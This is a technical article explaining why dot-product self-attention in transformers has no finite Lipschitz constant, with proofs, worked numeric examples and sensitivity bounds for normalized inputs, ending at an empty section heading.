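# Lipschitz continuity of dot-product attention and bounded-sensitivity alternatives

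## Lipschitz constants and how an attention layer works

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The Lipschitz constant measures this limit. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, the distance between any two outputs is at most three times the distance between their inputs. Self-attention is the core operation of the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, and it lets each piece of an input draw on all the others. Whether self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant matters for guaranteeing how a transformer reacts to a change in its input. The standard version, which compares pieces by dot products, has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large, but researchers have designed several variants that have one.

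*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) lists uses for a known Lipschitz constant in other kinds of network. One can use the constant to make a network invertible, stabilize its training, and prove that a small enough change to the input cannot change a prediction. Some guarantees about how well a network will perform on unseen data also depend on it.

### The definition and what it rules out

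A function $f$ from vectors to vectors is Lipschitz if some finite number $K$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, written $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. A function whose constant is below 1 is called a contraction because it brings any two points closer together.

Continuity is a much weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. It requires the change in output to shrink to zero as the change in input does, but it sets no rate. A differentiable function has a rate of change at each point, but there may be no limit on how large those rates get. The function $x^2$ is smooth, but it rises by 1 between 0 and 1 and by 201 between 100 and 101, and its slope keeps growing, so no single $K$ works on the whole line. The function $\tanh$, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, has a maximum slope of 1,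 so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Kim and colleagues give $\sqrt{|x|}$ as an example of a function that fails to be Lipschitz for a different reason. It is continuous, but its graph becomes vertical at 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval around 0. A Lipschitz function doesn't need a derivative everywhere. For example, $|x|$ has a corner at 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Global, bounded and local constants

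On the interval from $-R$ to $R$, $x^2$ has a Lipschitz constant of $2R$. Any continuously differentiable function also has a Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded region, and Kim and colleagues point out that dot-product attention is such a function. But the constant depends on the size of the region, so a bound for inputs of length 10 may not hold for inputs of length 20.

The local Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is near a single input $x$. A differentiable function approximately multiplies small changes in $x$ by its Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The local constant is the operator norm of this matrix, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gets the same number by taking the limit of the largest ratio of output change to input change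 in ever smaller neighbourhoods of $x$. For $x^2$, the local constant is $2|x|$.

For a continuously differentiable function, the global constant is the supremum of the local ones:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_x \|J_f(x)\|.$$

The argument has two halves. A very small step from $x$ in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most already produces a ratio close to $\|J_f(x)\|$, so the global constant cannot be smaller than any local one. For the other half, take two distant points and walk from one to the other in a straight line. The total change in output is the sum of the changes along the way,

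$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J_f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt,$$

and each of them is at most the largest Jacobian norm on the line times the length of the step.

The straight line between any two points has to stay inside the region, so Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, require the region to be convex. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, state the rule for open connected regions, which is too broad. On a horseshoe-shaped region, a function that measures distance along the horseshoe has a slope near 1 everywhere, but its values at the two tips are far apart even though the tips are close together. The error does not affect their bounds on attention, because the regions they use, in which every token lies within a ball, are convex.

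Given this formula, we can prove that a function is not Lipschitz by finding inputs at which the Jacobian norm grows without limit. Proving an upper bound on the constant requires an argument that covers every input, because measurements at sampled inputs give only a lower bound, however many inputs are sampled.

For 100 tokens of width 768, the Jacobian of an attention layer has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or close to six billion entries. To take a measurement without writing out this matrix, Castin and colleagues use the power method. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction that the Jacobian stretches most.

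### The number depends on the norm

The Lipschitz constant depends on which norm measures distance. Most work on attention uses one of two norms. The Euclidean norm over the whole sequence, also called the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of all tokens. The corresponding operator norm of a matrix is the spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the corresponding operator norm is the largest row sum of absolute values.

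A map's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. Replacing each of $n$ numbers with the first one has constant 1 in the maximum norm and $\sqrt{n}$ in the Euclidean norm, because moving the first number by 1 moves all $n$ outputs by 1. With 100 numbers, the two constants are 1 and 10. Attention does something close to this when many tokens attend to a single one, which Castin and colleagues identify as a case where the Euclidean constant grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The Euclidean constant can also be the smaller of the two. Adding up $n$ numbers has constant $\sqrt{n}$ in the Euclidean norm and $n$ in the maximum norm.

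The choice of norm does not affect whether a constant is finite. For a map that takes $N$ numbers to $N$ numbers, the two constants differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{N}$, but that is large enough to make it worthless to compare published bounds that use different norms. Constants below use the Euclidean norm unless another is named.

### Why multiplied constants overestimate

If $h$ stretches distances by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ and $g$ then stretches the result by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$, the two together obey

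$$\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ h)\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h).$$

Similarly, the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, $\mathrm{Lip}(f+g)\le \mathrm{Lip}(f)+\mathrm{Lip}(g)$. These rules let us bound a network's Lipschitz constant using the constants of its layers. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. Common activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between linear layers, have constants of about 1. Luo and colleagues give 1 for ReLU and about 1.13 for GELU.

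The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the constant of their composition, but it is often very loose. For two linear layers, the bound is reached only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but the composition leaves every vector unchanged and has constant 1. Nonlinear layers loosen the bound further, because the product uses the worst case of each layer even when no single input produces all of them.

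The product rule can give loose bounds even for networks without attention. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, tested it on small trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and two-dimensional inputs, which let them approximate the true constant by grid search. With four layers, the product rule gave 33 and the grid search 6.6. With ten layers, the product rule gave 19,248 and the grid search about 17, so the bound was more than a thousand times too high. Their refinement, which accounts for how the directions of successive layers line up, lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, still about 140 times too high. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

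### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most later work analyses. The input is a sequence of $n$ tokens, such as pieces of words, and each token is a vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries. A head, one unit of attention, has three learned weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each with $k$ rows and $d$ columns.

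The head first computes three vectors from every token: a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. Loosely, the query stands for what a token is looking for, the key for what it offers to a search, and the value for what it passes on. The head then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ by a dot product and divides by $\sqrt{k}$. The result is the attention score

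$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qx_i)^\top (W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{k}}=x_j^\top A\,x_i,\qquad A=\frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The score matrix $A$ determines how the head compares tokens. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $k$, so at $k=64$ a typical score would be about 8 in size without the division.

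That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of each query token into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^n e^{s_{il}}},\qquad f(X)_i=\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,W_Vx_j.$$

Suppose, for example, that the tokens are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, and that all weight matrices are 1. The token 2 has scores 0, 2 and 4, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, so its output is about 1.85. The token 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so its weights are equal and its output is the mean, 1.

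The symbols follow Castin and colleagues, except those for the weight matrices. Castin and colleagues write these matrices as $Q$, $K$ and $V$, but Vaswani and colleagues use those letters for the stacked queries, keys and values.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | sequence length, the number of tokens |
| $d$ | width, the number of entries in a token |
| $k$ | head size, the number of entries in a query, key or value |
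| $X$ | the whole input, tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ |
| $A$ | score matrix, $W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{k}$ |
| $P$ | the $n \times n$ matrix of attention weights $p_{ij}$ |
| $R$ | token radius, an upper bound on the Euclidean length of every token |

### How the softmax responds to its scores

The input affects the head's output both by supplying the values and by determining the attention weights. If the weight matrix $P$ were fixed, the head would be a linear map with Lipschitz constant $\|P\|_2\|W_V\|_2$, where $\|P\|_2$ lies between 1 and $\sqrt{n}$. The analysis is harder because the weights change with the input, so the first step is to determine how they respond to the scores.

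Write $p$ for the weights of one query token. The logarithm of $p_i$ is $s_i$ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Its derivative with respect to $s_j$ is therefore $1-p_j$ when $i=j$ and $-p_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by $p_i$ gives the Jacobian of the softmax:

$$J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

Nair derives the Lipschitz constant from the softmax Jacobian. The absolute values in row $i$ sum to $p_i(1-p_i)+p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j=2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns have the same bound, and a standard inequality extends it to the spectral norm and every other $p$-norm. The bound cannot be improved. In the Euclidean norm, the Jacobian's norm is closest to 1/2 when two scores tie for highest and the rest are far lower, because a small change in either score then shifts weight between the two. When one weight is almost 1, the Jacobian is almost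 zero, and small changes in the scores barely affect the head's output.

Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. Nair also perturbed the scores inside trained language models and found ratios of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, so near-ties of this kind occur on ordinary text. Multiplying all scores by a score scale $\lambda$ changes the constant to $\lambda/2$.

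The softmax is therefore Lipschitz as a function of its scores, but the scores are not Lipschitz as functions of the tokens, because each is a product of two tokens. A small change $\varepsilon$ in token $i$ changes its score with a different token $j$ by $x_j^\top A\,\varepsilon$, which grows with the length of $x_j$, just as the slope of $x^2$ grows with $x$. A bound on the softmax alone does not limit this change in the score.

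### The parts around the head

A transformer layer uses multi-head attention, which runs several heads in parallel, multiplies each head's output by its own output matrix and adds the results. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has width 512 and eight heads of size 64. By the rules for sums and compositions, the Lipschitz constant of multi-head attention is at most the sum over heads of each head's constant times the spectral norm of its output matrix. Models that generate text also use a mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

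The layer then adds its input back to the result and outputs $x+f(x)$. This is a residual connection, and $f$ is the residual branch. By the addition rule, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most $1+\mathrm{Lip}(f)$.

Normalization layers limit the length of the tokens. LayerNorm subtracts from each token the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm omits the mean subtraction and the shift. It rescales each token to length $\sqrt{d}$ and then applies the gains. The original transformer normalizes after each residual addition and most newer ones normalize before the attention step, but Castin and colleagues observe that attention receives normalized tokens either way. Their length is therefore at most $R$, a bound that depends only on the learned parameters. With RMSNorm, all gains equal to 1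 and width $d = 512$, every token has length $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6.

The sensitivity remains because RMSNorm magnifies changes in a short token when it rescales the token to a fixed length. Halving the token's length doubles RMSNorm's local Lipschitz constant. Practical implementations add a small number to the denominator, which keeps the constant finite but can leave it large.

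## Why dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz in any $p$-norm, the family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. They did this by finding inputs at which the Jacobian grows without limit. Showing that one entry is unbounded is enough, because a matrix's operator norm is at least as large as the absolute value of any of its entries. They used the derivative of one token's output with respect to that same token.

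### The slope of an output in its own token

The proof is easiest to follow when the tokens are single numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The score matrix is then a number $a$, and the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is $a\,x_i x_j$. With a value weight of 1, the output for token $i$ is the weighted mean

$$m_i=\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Moving $x_i$ changes this mean in two ways. The number $x_i$ is itself one of the values, with weight $p_{ii}$. Moving it also changes the scores, and through them the weights. By the softmax Jacobian, small changes $\delta_j$ in the scores of token $i$ shift the mean by

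$$\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,(x_j-m_i)\,\delta_j .$$

So a higher score for a token above the mean pulls the mean up, and it pulls harder the further away that token lies.

When $x_i$ moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its score with a different token $j$ changes by $a\,x_j\,\varepsilon$. Its score with itself is $a\,x_i^2$, which changes by $2a\,x_i\,\varepsilon$ because $x_i$ is both the query and the key. Putting these changes into the sum gives the diagonal entry of the Jacobian:

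$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_i}=p_{ii}+a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,p_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i-m_i),\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,x_j^2-m_i^2 .$$

Kim and colleagues write the middle quantity as $X^\top P^{(i)}X$, where $P^{(i)}$ is the softmax Jacobian for token $i$. They observe that it equals $\mathrm{Var}_i$, the variance of a number drawn at random from the tokens, with $x_j$ chosen with probability $p_{ij}$. This variance is zero only when all the tokens are equal, and it is large when attention is divided among tokens that lie far apart.

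### Setting the query token to zero

Moving the tokens apart usually shrinks this variance toward zero, because it also moves the scores apart, and the softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token.

The proof gets around this by setting $x_i=0$. Every score of token $i$ is then zero, wherever the other tokens are, so every weight is $1/n$. The last term of the slope disappears, which leaves

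$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac1n+a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where the variance is now the ordinary one, with equal weights. The other tokens can move as far apart as we like without changing the weights, so the variance has no upper limit. If $a$ is positive, the slope grows towards infinity. If $a$ is negative, it falls towards minus infinity. Either way its absolute value exceeds any proposed constant $K$, which completes the proof for single numbers.

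At $x_i=0$ the output for token $i$ is the average of all the tokens. Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero shifts weight toward the tokens on one side, and the shift is faster when those tokens are farther from zero. Moving one of the other tokens changes the output for token $i$ only at the rate $1/n$, because the weights at $x_i=0$ do not depend on the other tokens.

### An example with three tokens

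Take $a=1$ and the tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$. Their average is 0 and their variance is $2t^2/3$, so the slope of the first output in the first token is

$$\frac13+\frac{2t^2}{3}=\frac{1+2t^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$.

Comparing two inputs in the example also shows the failure without calculus. With $t=10$, suppose the first token moves from 0 to 0.1. Its scores with the three tokens go from 0, 0 and 0 to 0.01, 1 and −1. Its weights go from a third each to about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output goes from 0 to about 5.8. That output alone moves nearly 58 times as far as the input. The ratio is a little below the slope of 67 because the curve flattens as the weights shift.

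The same calculation with a step of $1/t$ gives the following.

| $t$ | Slope of the first output at 0 | Move of the first token | Move of the first output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |

For large $t$ the output moves by about $0.575\,t$ while the input moves by $1/t$, so the ratio grows like $0.575\,t^2$. The other two outputs may also move, which can only increase the total distance between the outputs.

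### Tokens that are vectors

When the tokens are vectors, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. Let $m_i$ now be the weighted mean of the token vectors, and let

$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,(x_j-m_i)(x_j-m_i)^\top$$

be their covariance matrix under the attention weights of token $i$. The block of the Jacobian that describes how output $i$ responds to token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=W_V\Big[C_iA+p_{ii}\,(x_i-m_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top+p_{ii}\,I\Big],$$

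where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term has its counterpart in the scalar formula. Setting $x_i=0$ again makes the weights equal and removes the middle term, so the block becomes $W_V(CA+I/n)$, where $C$ is the ordinary covariance matrix of the tokens. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and these have no upper limit.

Kim and colleagues leave $W_V$ out of their calculation, arguing that it is only a linear map, and prove that the average of the tokens before $W_V$ is applied is not Lipschitz. This leaves a small gap, because when $k < d$ the $k \times d$ matrix $W_V$ sends some directions to zero and could in principle erase exactly the part that grows. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) restates the argument with the value matrix kept in the Jacobian, which makes the gap easy to close.

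Take three tokens 0, $tu$ and $-tu$ for some direction $u$. Their covariance is $\tfrac{2t^2}{3}uu^\top$, and the growing part of the block is

$$\frac{2t^2}{3}\,(W_Vu)(A^\top u)^\top .$$

This grows without limit unless $W_Vu$ or $A^\top u$ is zero. If $W_V$ and $A$ are both non-zero, $W_V$ and $A^\top$ each send only a proper subspace to zero. Two proper subspaces can't cover the whole space, so there is always a direction $u$ for which $W_Vu$ and $A^\top u$ are both non-zero.

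Suppose, for instance, that the tokens lie in a plane, the score of two tokens is the product of their first coordinates, and each token's value is its second coordinate. With the tokens $(0,0)$, $(t,t)$ and $(-t,-t)$, the slope of the first output in the first coordinate of its own token is $2t^2/3$. This slope requires the tokens to be spread along both coordinates. If they are spread only along the first, all the values are equal and the output doesn't change. If they are spread only along the second, with every first coordinate at zero, the first token's scores with the other tokens stay at zero when it moves.

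### Which premises the proof needs

Kim and colleagues assume that the query, key, value and output matrices are non-zero, which is slightly too weak. If $W_Q$ fills only the first entry of each query and $W_K$ only the second entry of each key, both matrices are non-zero but every dot product is zero. The head then takes a plain average of the values, which is linear and therefore Lipschitz. The right assumption for a single head is that the score matrix $A$ and the value matrix are non-zero.

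Multi-head attention has another exception, since two identical heads with opposite output matrices cancel and the layer outputs zero for every input. This is a counterexample to Kim and colleagues' reasoning that multi-head attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant because it is a linear combination of the heads. These exceptions need exact relations between the weights, which random initial weights from a continuous distribution avoid with probability 1. They are therefore more a flaw in the theorem's wording than a way for real models to have a finite Lipschitz constant.

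The sequence must also have at least two tokens. With one token, the softmax returns a weight of 1, so the head computes $W_Vx_1$ and its Lipschitz constant is $\|W_V\|_2$. With two tokens, 0 and $t$, and $a=1$, the slope is already $1/2+t^2/4$. The two tokens must differ, because equal tokens have no variance, but a Lipschitz constant must hold for every input, including those with distinct tokens.

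Self-attention still has no finite Lipschitz constant under the mask used in text generation. Kim and colleagues note that each masked output equals ordinary attention over the tokens left visible. The first token attends only to itself, so its output is linear, but any later token can take the role of the zero token, with the tokens before it spread out.

In two or more dimensions, the argument also works when no token is exactly zero, as may be the case in a real model. It requires a query that gives the same score to tokens that are far apart, and a non-zero query does this for tokens spread at right angles to the direction it scores. Let $A$ and $W_V$ be the identity in the plane, and take the tokens $(1,0)$, $(0,t)$ and $(0,-t)$. The first token has scores 1, 0 and 0 for every $t$, so its weights stay at about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The derivative of its second output coordinate with respect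 to its own second input coordinate is about $0.58+0.42\,t^2$, or 43 for $t=10$. Keeping tokens away from zero would therefore not be enough to make attention Lipschitz.

The last premise is that inputs can be arbitrarily large, and without it the theorem fails.

### Why a Lipschitz softmax is not enough

The softmax's Lipschitz bound of 1/2 does not extend to the whole attention layer, because the scores are products of two tokens. After the softmax, the layer also multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input.

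Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 with $t=10$ shows how much each stage contributes. The scores move by a Euclidean distance of 1.41, about 14 times as far as the token. The weights then move by 0.42, or 0.30 times as far as the scores, which is well within the softmax's limit. The output moves by 5.8, about 14 times as far as the weights. Moving the token by 0.01 with $t=100$ still gives a softmax factor of about 0.30, but the factors before and after it are both about ten times larger. The growth with $t^2$ comes from these two factors, which reflect how quickly the scores respond and how far apart the values lie.

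A lemma in *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) does not account for this growth. It states that if the query, key and value matrices have spectral norm at most 1, attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{d/k}$, which equals 1 when tokens and queries have the same width. The proof starts from the Lipschitz constant of the softmax and cites Kim and colleagues for the full computation, although they prove the opposite. The three-token example meets every assumption of the lemma. Its width, head size and weights are all 1, so the lemma's bound is 1, but at $t=10$ one entry of the Jacobian is 67. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) correctly state that feed-forward networks built from standard layers are Lipschitz, with attention layers as the exception.

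### Why bias terms do not help

Many implementations add a learned bias vector to the queries, keys and values. The proof uses a query of zero, and a nonzero query bias gives a zero token a nonzero query, so the bias might seem to block the proof.

The key and value biases do not affect the attention weights. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, show that a key bias adds the same number to all the scores of a given query, which does not change the softmax's output. The value bias passes through the weighted average unchanged and adds a constant to the output. They confirmed this on trained models. When they replaced the key biases of RoBERTa-large, a language model, with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.1%.

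The remaining term, the query bias $b_Q$, only changes where the function is steep. Kim and colleagues choose the token $x_i$ so that $W_Qx_i+b_Q=0$, which is possible whenever $W_Q$ has full rank, as almost every matrix does. This token's query is zero, so it attends uniformly to all tokens, and the variance of the other tokens can again grow without bound.

Suppose a bias of 5 is added to the query in the scalar example, so that the query of a token $x$ is $x+5$. The weights are now equal when the first token is −5. With the other two tokens at 10 and −10, the slope there is $1/3$ plus the variance of −5, 10 and −10, or about 72.6. The slope at zero was 67 without the bias, so the bias makes the worst slope slightly larger in this case.

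### Sequence length is not the cause

The theorem holds at any fixed sequence length of two or more, but some later summaries attribute the lack of a finite Lipschitz constant partly to length. Luo and colleagues write that attention is not globally Lipschitz because its Lipschitz bound grows with the sequence length and the input norm, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the same explanation.

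The explanation has two faults. First, attention over a thousand tokens could have a larger constant than attention over three tokens, but both functions would still be Lipschitz if their constants were finite. Growth with length would only rule out a single constant for all lengths. Second, a growing upper bound doesn't show that the true constant grows, because the bound may be loose. Proving that no finite constant exists requires inputs at which the slope grows without bound, and Kim and colleagues construct such inputs.

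In their construction, sequence length has little effect on the diagonal entry. If one token is at 0 and the rest are split equally between 10 and −10, the entry is about 67 with three tokens and about 99 with 101. It cannot exceed 100 at any length, because it equals the variance of the tokens, and numbers between −10 and 10 cannot have a variance above 100. Length does affect the norm of the whole Jacobian, but it cannot make that norm infinite while the tokens stay bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) correctly summarizes the theorem by stating that the constant becomes unbounded as the norms of the inputs diverge.

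### How far the theorem reaches

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, so the theorem does not describe how attention behaves on typical inputs. In the three-token example, the output is steep only over a narrow range. With $t=10$, the slope is 67 when the first token is 0 but only about 0.009 when it is 1, because nearly all the weight is then on the token at 10. The output always stays between −10 and 10, so it cannot keep rising steeply for long. It rises by almost 20 as the first token goes from −1 to 1, an average slope of about 10.

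Whether a trained model ever receives inputs in such a stretch is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues warn of undesirable behaviour, such as unstable training, when some tokens are close to zero and others are large. Their warning is plausible given where the slope is high, but it does not follow from the theorem, which would hold even if no real text produced such tokens. This is one reason to measure sensitivity at particular inputs instead. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) does so using local Lipschitz constants, because dot-product attention has no global one. It credits Kim and colleagues with the first closed formula for the Jacobian of a single head, which makes such local analysis possible.

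Kim and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. They used gradient-based optimization to search for the input that maximizes the Jacobian norm of an attention layer with trained weights, measured in the maximum norm. A finite Lipschitz constant would have capped this value, but the norm kept increasing, with oscillations that they attribute to the optimizer's momentum. A finite search cannot prove that the norm is unbounded, as the theorem does, but it gives evidence that the trained weights are not among the exceptional ones for which the growing terms cancel. The optimizer could choose any vectors as tokens, so the result does not show that text can produce the vectors it found.

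For tokens of length at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but the construction of Kim and colleagues gives a lower bound on it. Setting $t=R$ in the three-token example gives a slope of $(1+2R^2)/3$, so Castin and colleagues read the proof as a lower bound that grows with $R^2$.

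## Bounded inputs: how sensitivity grows with token size and sequence length

The proof that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant relies on tokens of unbounded norm, but normalization layers in real transformers bound the norm. The constant is finite on normalized inputs, so the question is how large it is.

RMSNorm puts every token on an ellipsoid centred at zero, and LayerNorm puts it on an ellipsoid centred at the learned shift. With gains $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, no token is longer than

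$$R=\sqrt d\,\max_i|\gamma_i|+|\beta|.$$

If all gains are 1 and the shift is zero, $R^2$ equals the width $d$. Castin and colleagues studied versions of BERT and GPT-2 with a width of 768, which gives $R\approx 27.7$. They found token vectors of exactly this length in a randomly initialized GPT-2, and average lengths of about 15.5 and 21.5 in two pretrained BERT models. Kim and colleagues instead redesigned the scores so that the Lipschitz constant would not depend on the input range.

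### An upper bound

Suppose each token $x_j$ moves by a small amount $\varepsilon_j$. The output for token $i$ then moves by

$$W_V\Big[\sum_j p_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j+\sum_j p_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,(Ax_i)^\top\varepsilon_j+\sum_j p_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_j^\top A\,\varepsilon_i\Big],$$

where $m_i$ is the mean of the tokens under the attention weights of token $i$. The value term, $\sum_j p_{ij}\varepsilon_j$, is the movement of the things being averaged. The key term, which contains $(Ax_i)^\top\varepsilon_j$, arises because the other tokens become more or less attractive to token $i$ as they move. The query term, which contains $A\varepsilon_i$, arises because token $i$ itself looks for something different.

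The size of the key and query terms depends on $S=\|A\|_2R^2$, which bounds the size of any attention score. One factor of $R$ comes from how fast a score changes as a token moves, and the other from the spread of the tokens being averaged, whose weighted mean squared distance from $m_i$ is at most $R^2$. Over the whole sequence, the query term therefore multiplies the size of an input change by at most $S$. The value and key terms also depend on the total attention a token receives, $c_j=\sum_i p_{ij}$. This total can be as large as $n$, so the value term multiplies the size of a change by at most $\sqrt n$ and the key term by at most $S\sqrt n$.

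Castin and colleagues combine the terms into a bound for all sequences of $n$ tokens of length at most $R$:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

The factor $\|W_V\|_2$ comes from the value matrix, and the $\sqrt3$ comes from adding the three terms with the inequality $(a+b+c)^2\le3(a^2+b^2+c^2)$. The rest is $S^2=\|A\|_2^2R^4$ times a multiple of the sequence length $n$, plus $n$ for the value term. When $S$ is large, the bound is therefore proportional to $R^2\sqrt n$.

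For 100 tokens, $R^2=768$ and matrices $A$ and $W_V$ of spectral norm 1, the bound is about 26,600. The theorem has a factor of $4n+1$ where its proof gives only $n+1$, and using $n+1$ halves the bound. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* presents $\sqrt n\,(1+2S)$ as a constant-factor improvement. This is tighter than the theorem as stated but, for large $S$, slightly looser than the bound from the original proof. Adding the limits on the three terms gives a tighter bound than either.

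| Upper bound, for a value matrix of norm 1 | Value at $n=100$, $S=768$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt3\,\sqrt{S^2(4n+1)+n}$ | 26,600 |
| $\sqrt n\,(1+2S)$ | 15,400 |
| $\sqrt3\,\sqrt{S^2(n+1)+n}$ | 13,400 |
| $\sqrt n\,(1+S)+S$ | 8,500 |

A small score matrix changes the picture completely. With $S=1$, the first formula gives 39 for the same 100 tokens.

### Why the square root of n appears

The value term reaches $\sqrt n$ when every token puts all its weight on the same token, because all $n$ outputs then copy any change in that token. If attention is spread evenly, every token receives a total attention of 1, and the value term does not amplify changes, however long the sequence. Castin and colleagues' simplest example is a sequence of identical tokens, where the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 at any length.

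The growth also depends on how one measures the change. If the size of a change is the largest movement of any single token, each output moves at most $\|W_V\|_2(1+2S)$ times as far as the input, and this bound does not depend on $n$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds attention in a norm of this kind, also without a factor for sequence length. The $\sqrt n$ therefore matters for the combined movement of all outputs but does not weaken the guarantee for any single one. The paper also omits layer normalization, so it must first bound how large the tokens can become at each layer.

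To show that $\sqrt n$ is unavoidable in the Euclidean norm, Castin and colleagues construct inputs that come close to the case where every token attends to one. Let $u$ be a unit eigenvector of $A$ with a positive eigenvalue $\gamma_1$. They put one token at $Ru$ and all the others at $Ru/2$. Each of the shorter tokens then has a higher score with the long one than with its neighbours, by $\gamma_1R^2/4$. For a negative eigenvalue they use $Ru$ and $-Ru$. With an identity value matrix, this gives

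$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\max(-\gamma_{\min},\ \gamma_{\max}/8),$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest real eigenvalues of $A$. As long as $n$ is at most $1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the right-hand side is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. They estimate $R^2\gamma$ at between 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. Even at 100 the condition allows about $10^{86}$ tokens, so every real sequence meets it.

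But for 100 tokens, this lower bound is only about 10, while the upper bound is in the thousands. Castin and colleagues call their upper bound tight for realistic lengths, by which they mean that its growth with $n$ is tight. The lower bound does not establish whether sensitivity can grow in proportion to $R^2\sqrt n$ at such lengths.

A two-dimensional example shows that it can. The score of a query token with a key token is the first coordinate of the query token times the second coordinate of the key token, so $\|A\|_2=1$, and each token is its own value. There are 99 tokens at $(27.71,\,0)$ and one at $(-27.71,\,0.166)$, with zeros in the other 766 coordinates. All of them have length $\sqrt{768}$, so RMSNorm with unit gains could output them. Each of the 99 has a score of 0 with every token in its group and about 4.6 with the lone token. Since $e^{4.6}$ is about 99, each of the 99 puts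 about half its attention weight on the lone token and half on the group.

Raising the lone token's second coordinate by 0.01 raises its score with each of the other 99 tokens by 0.277 and its weight from 0.5 to 0.569. The two positions lie 55 apart, so each of the 99 outputs moves by 3.8. Together the outputs move by 38, which is 3,800 times as far as the input. Normalization makes the constant finite, but its worst case over weight matrices of norm 1 is still between 3,800 and 8,500.

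### Very long sequences and very large tokens

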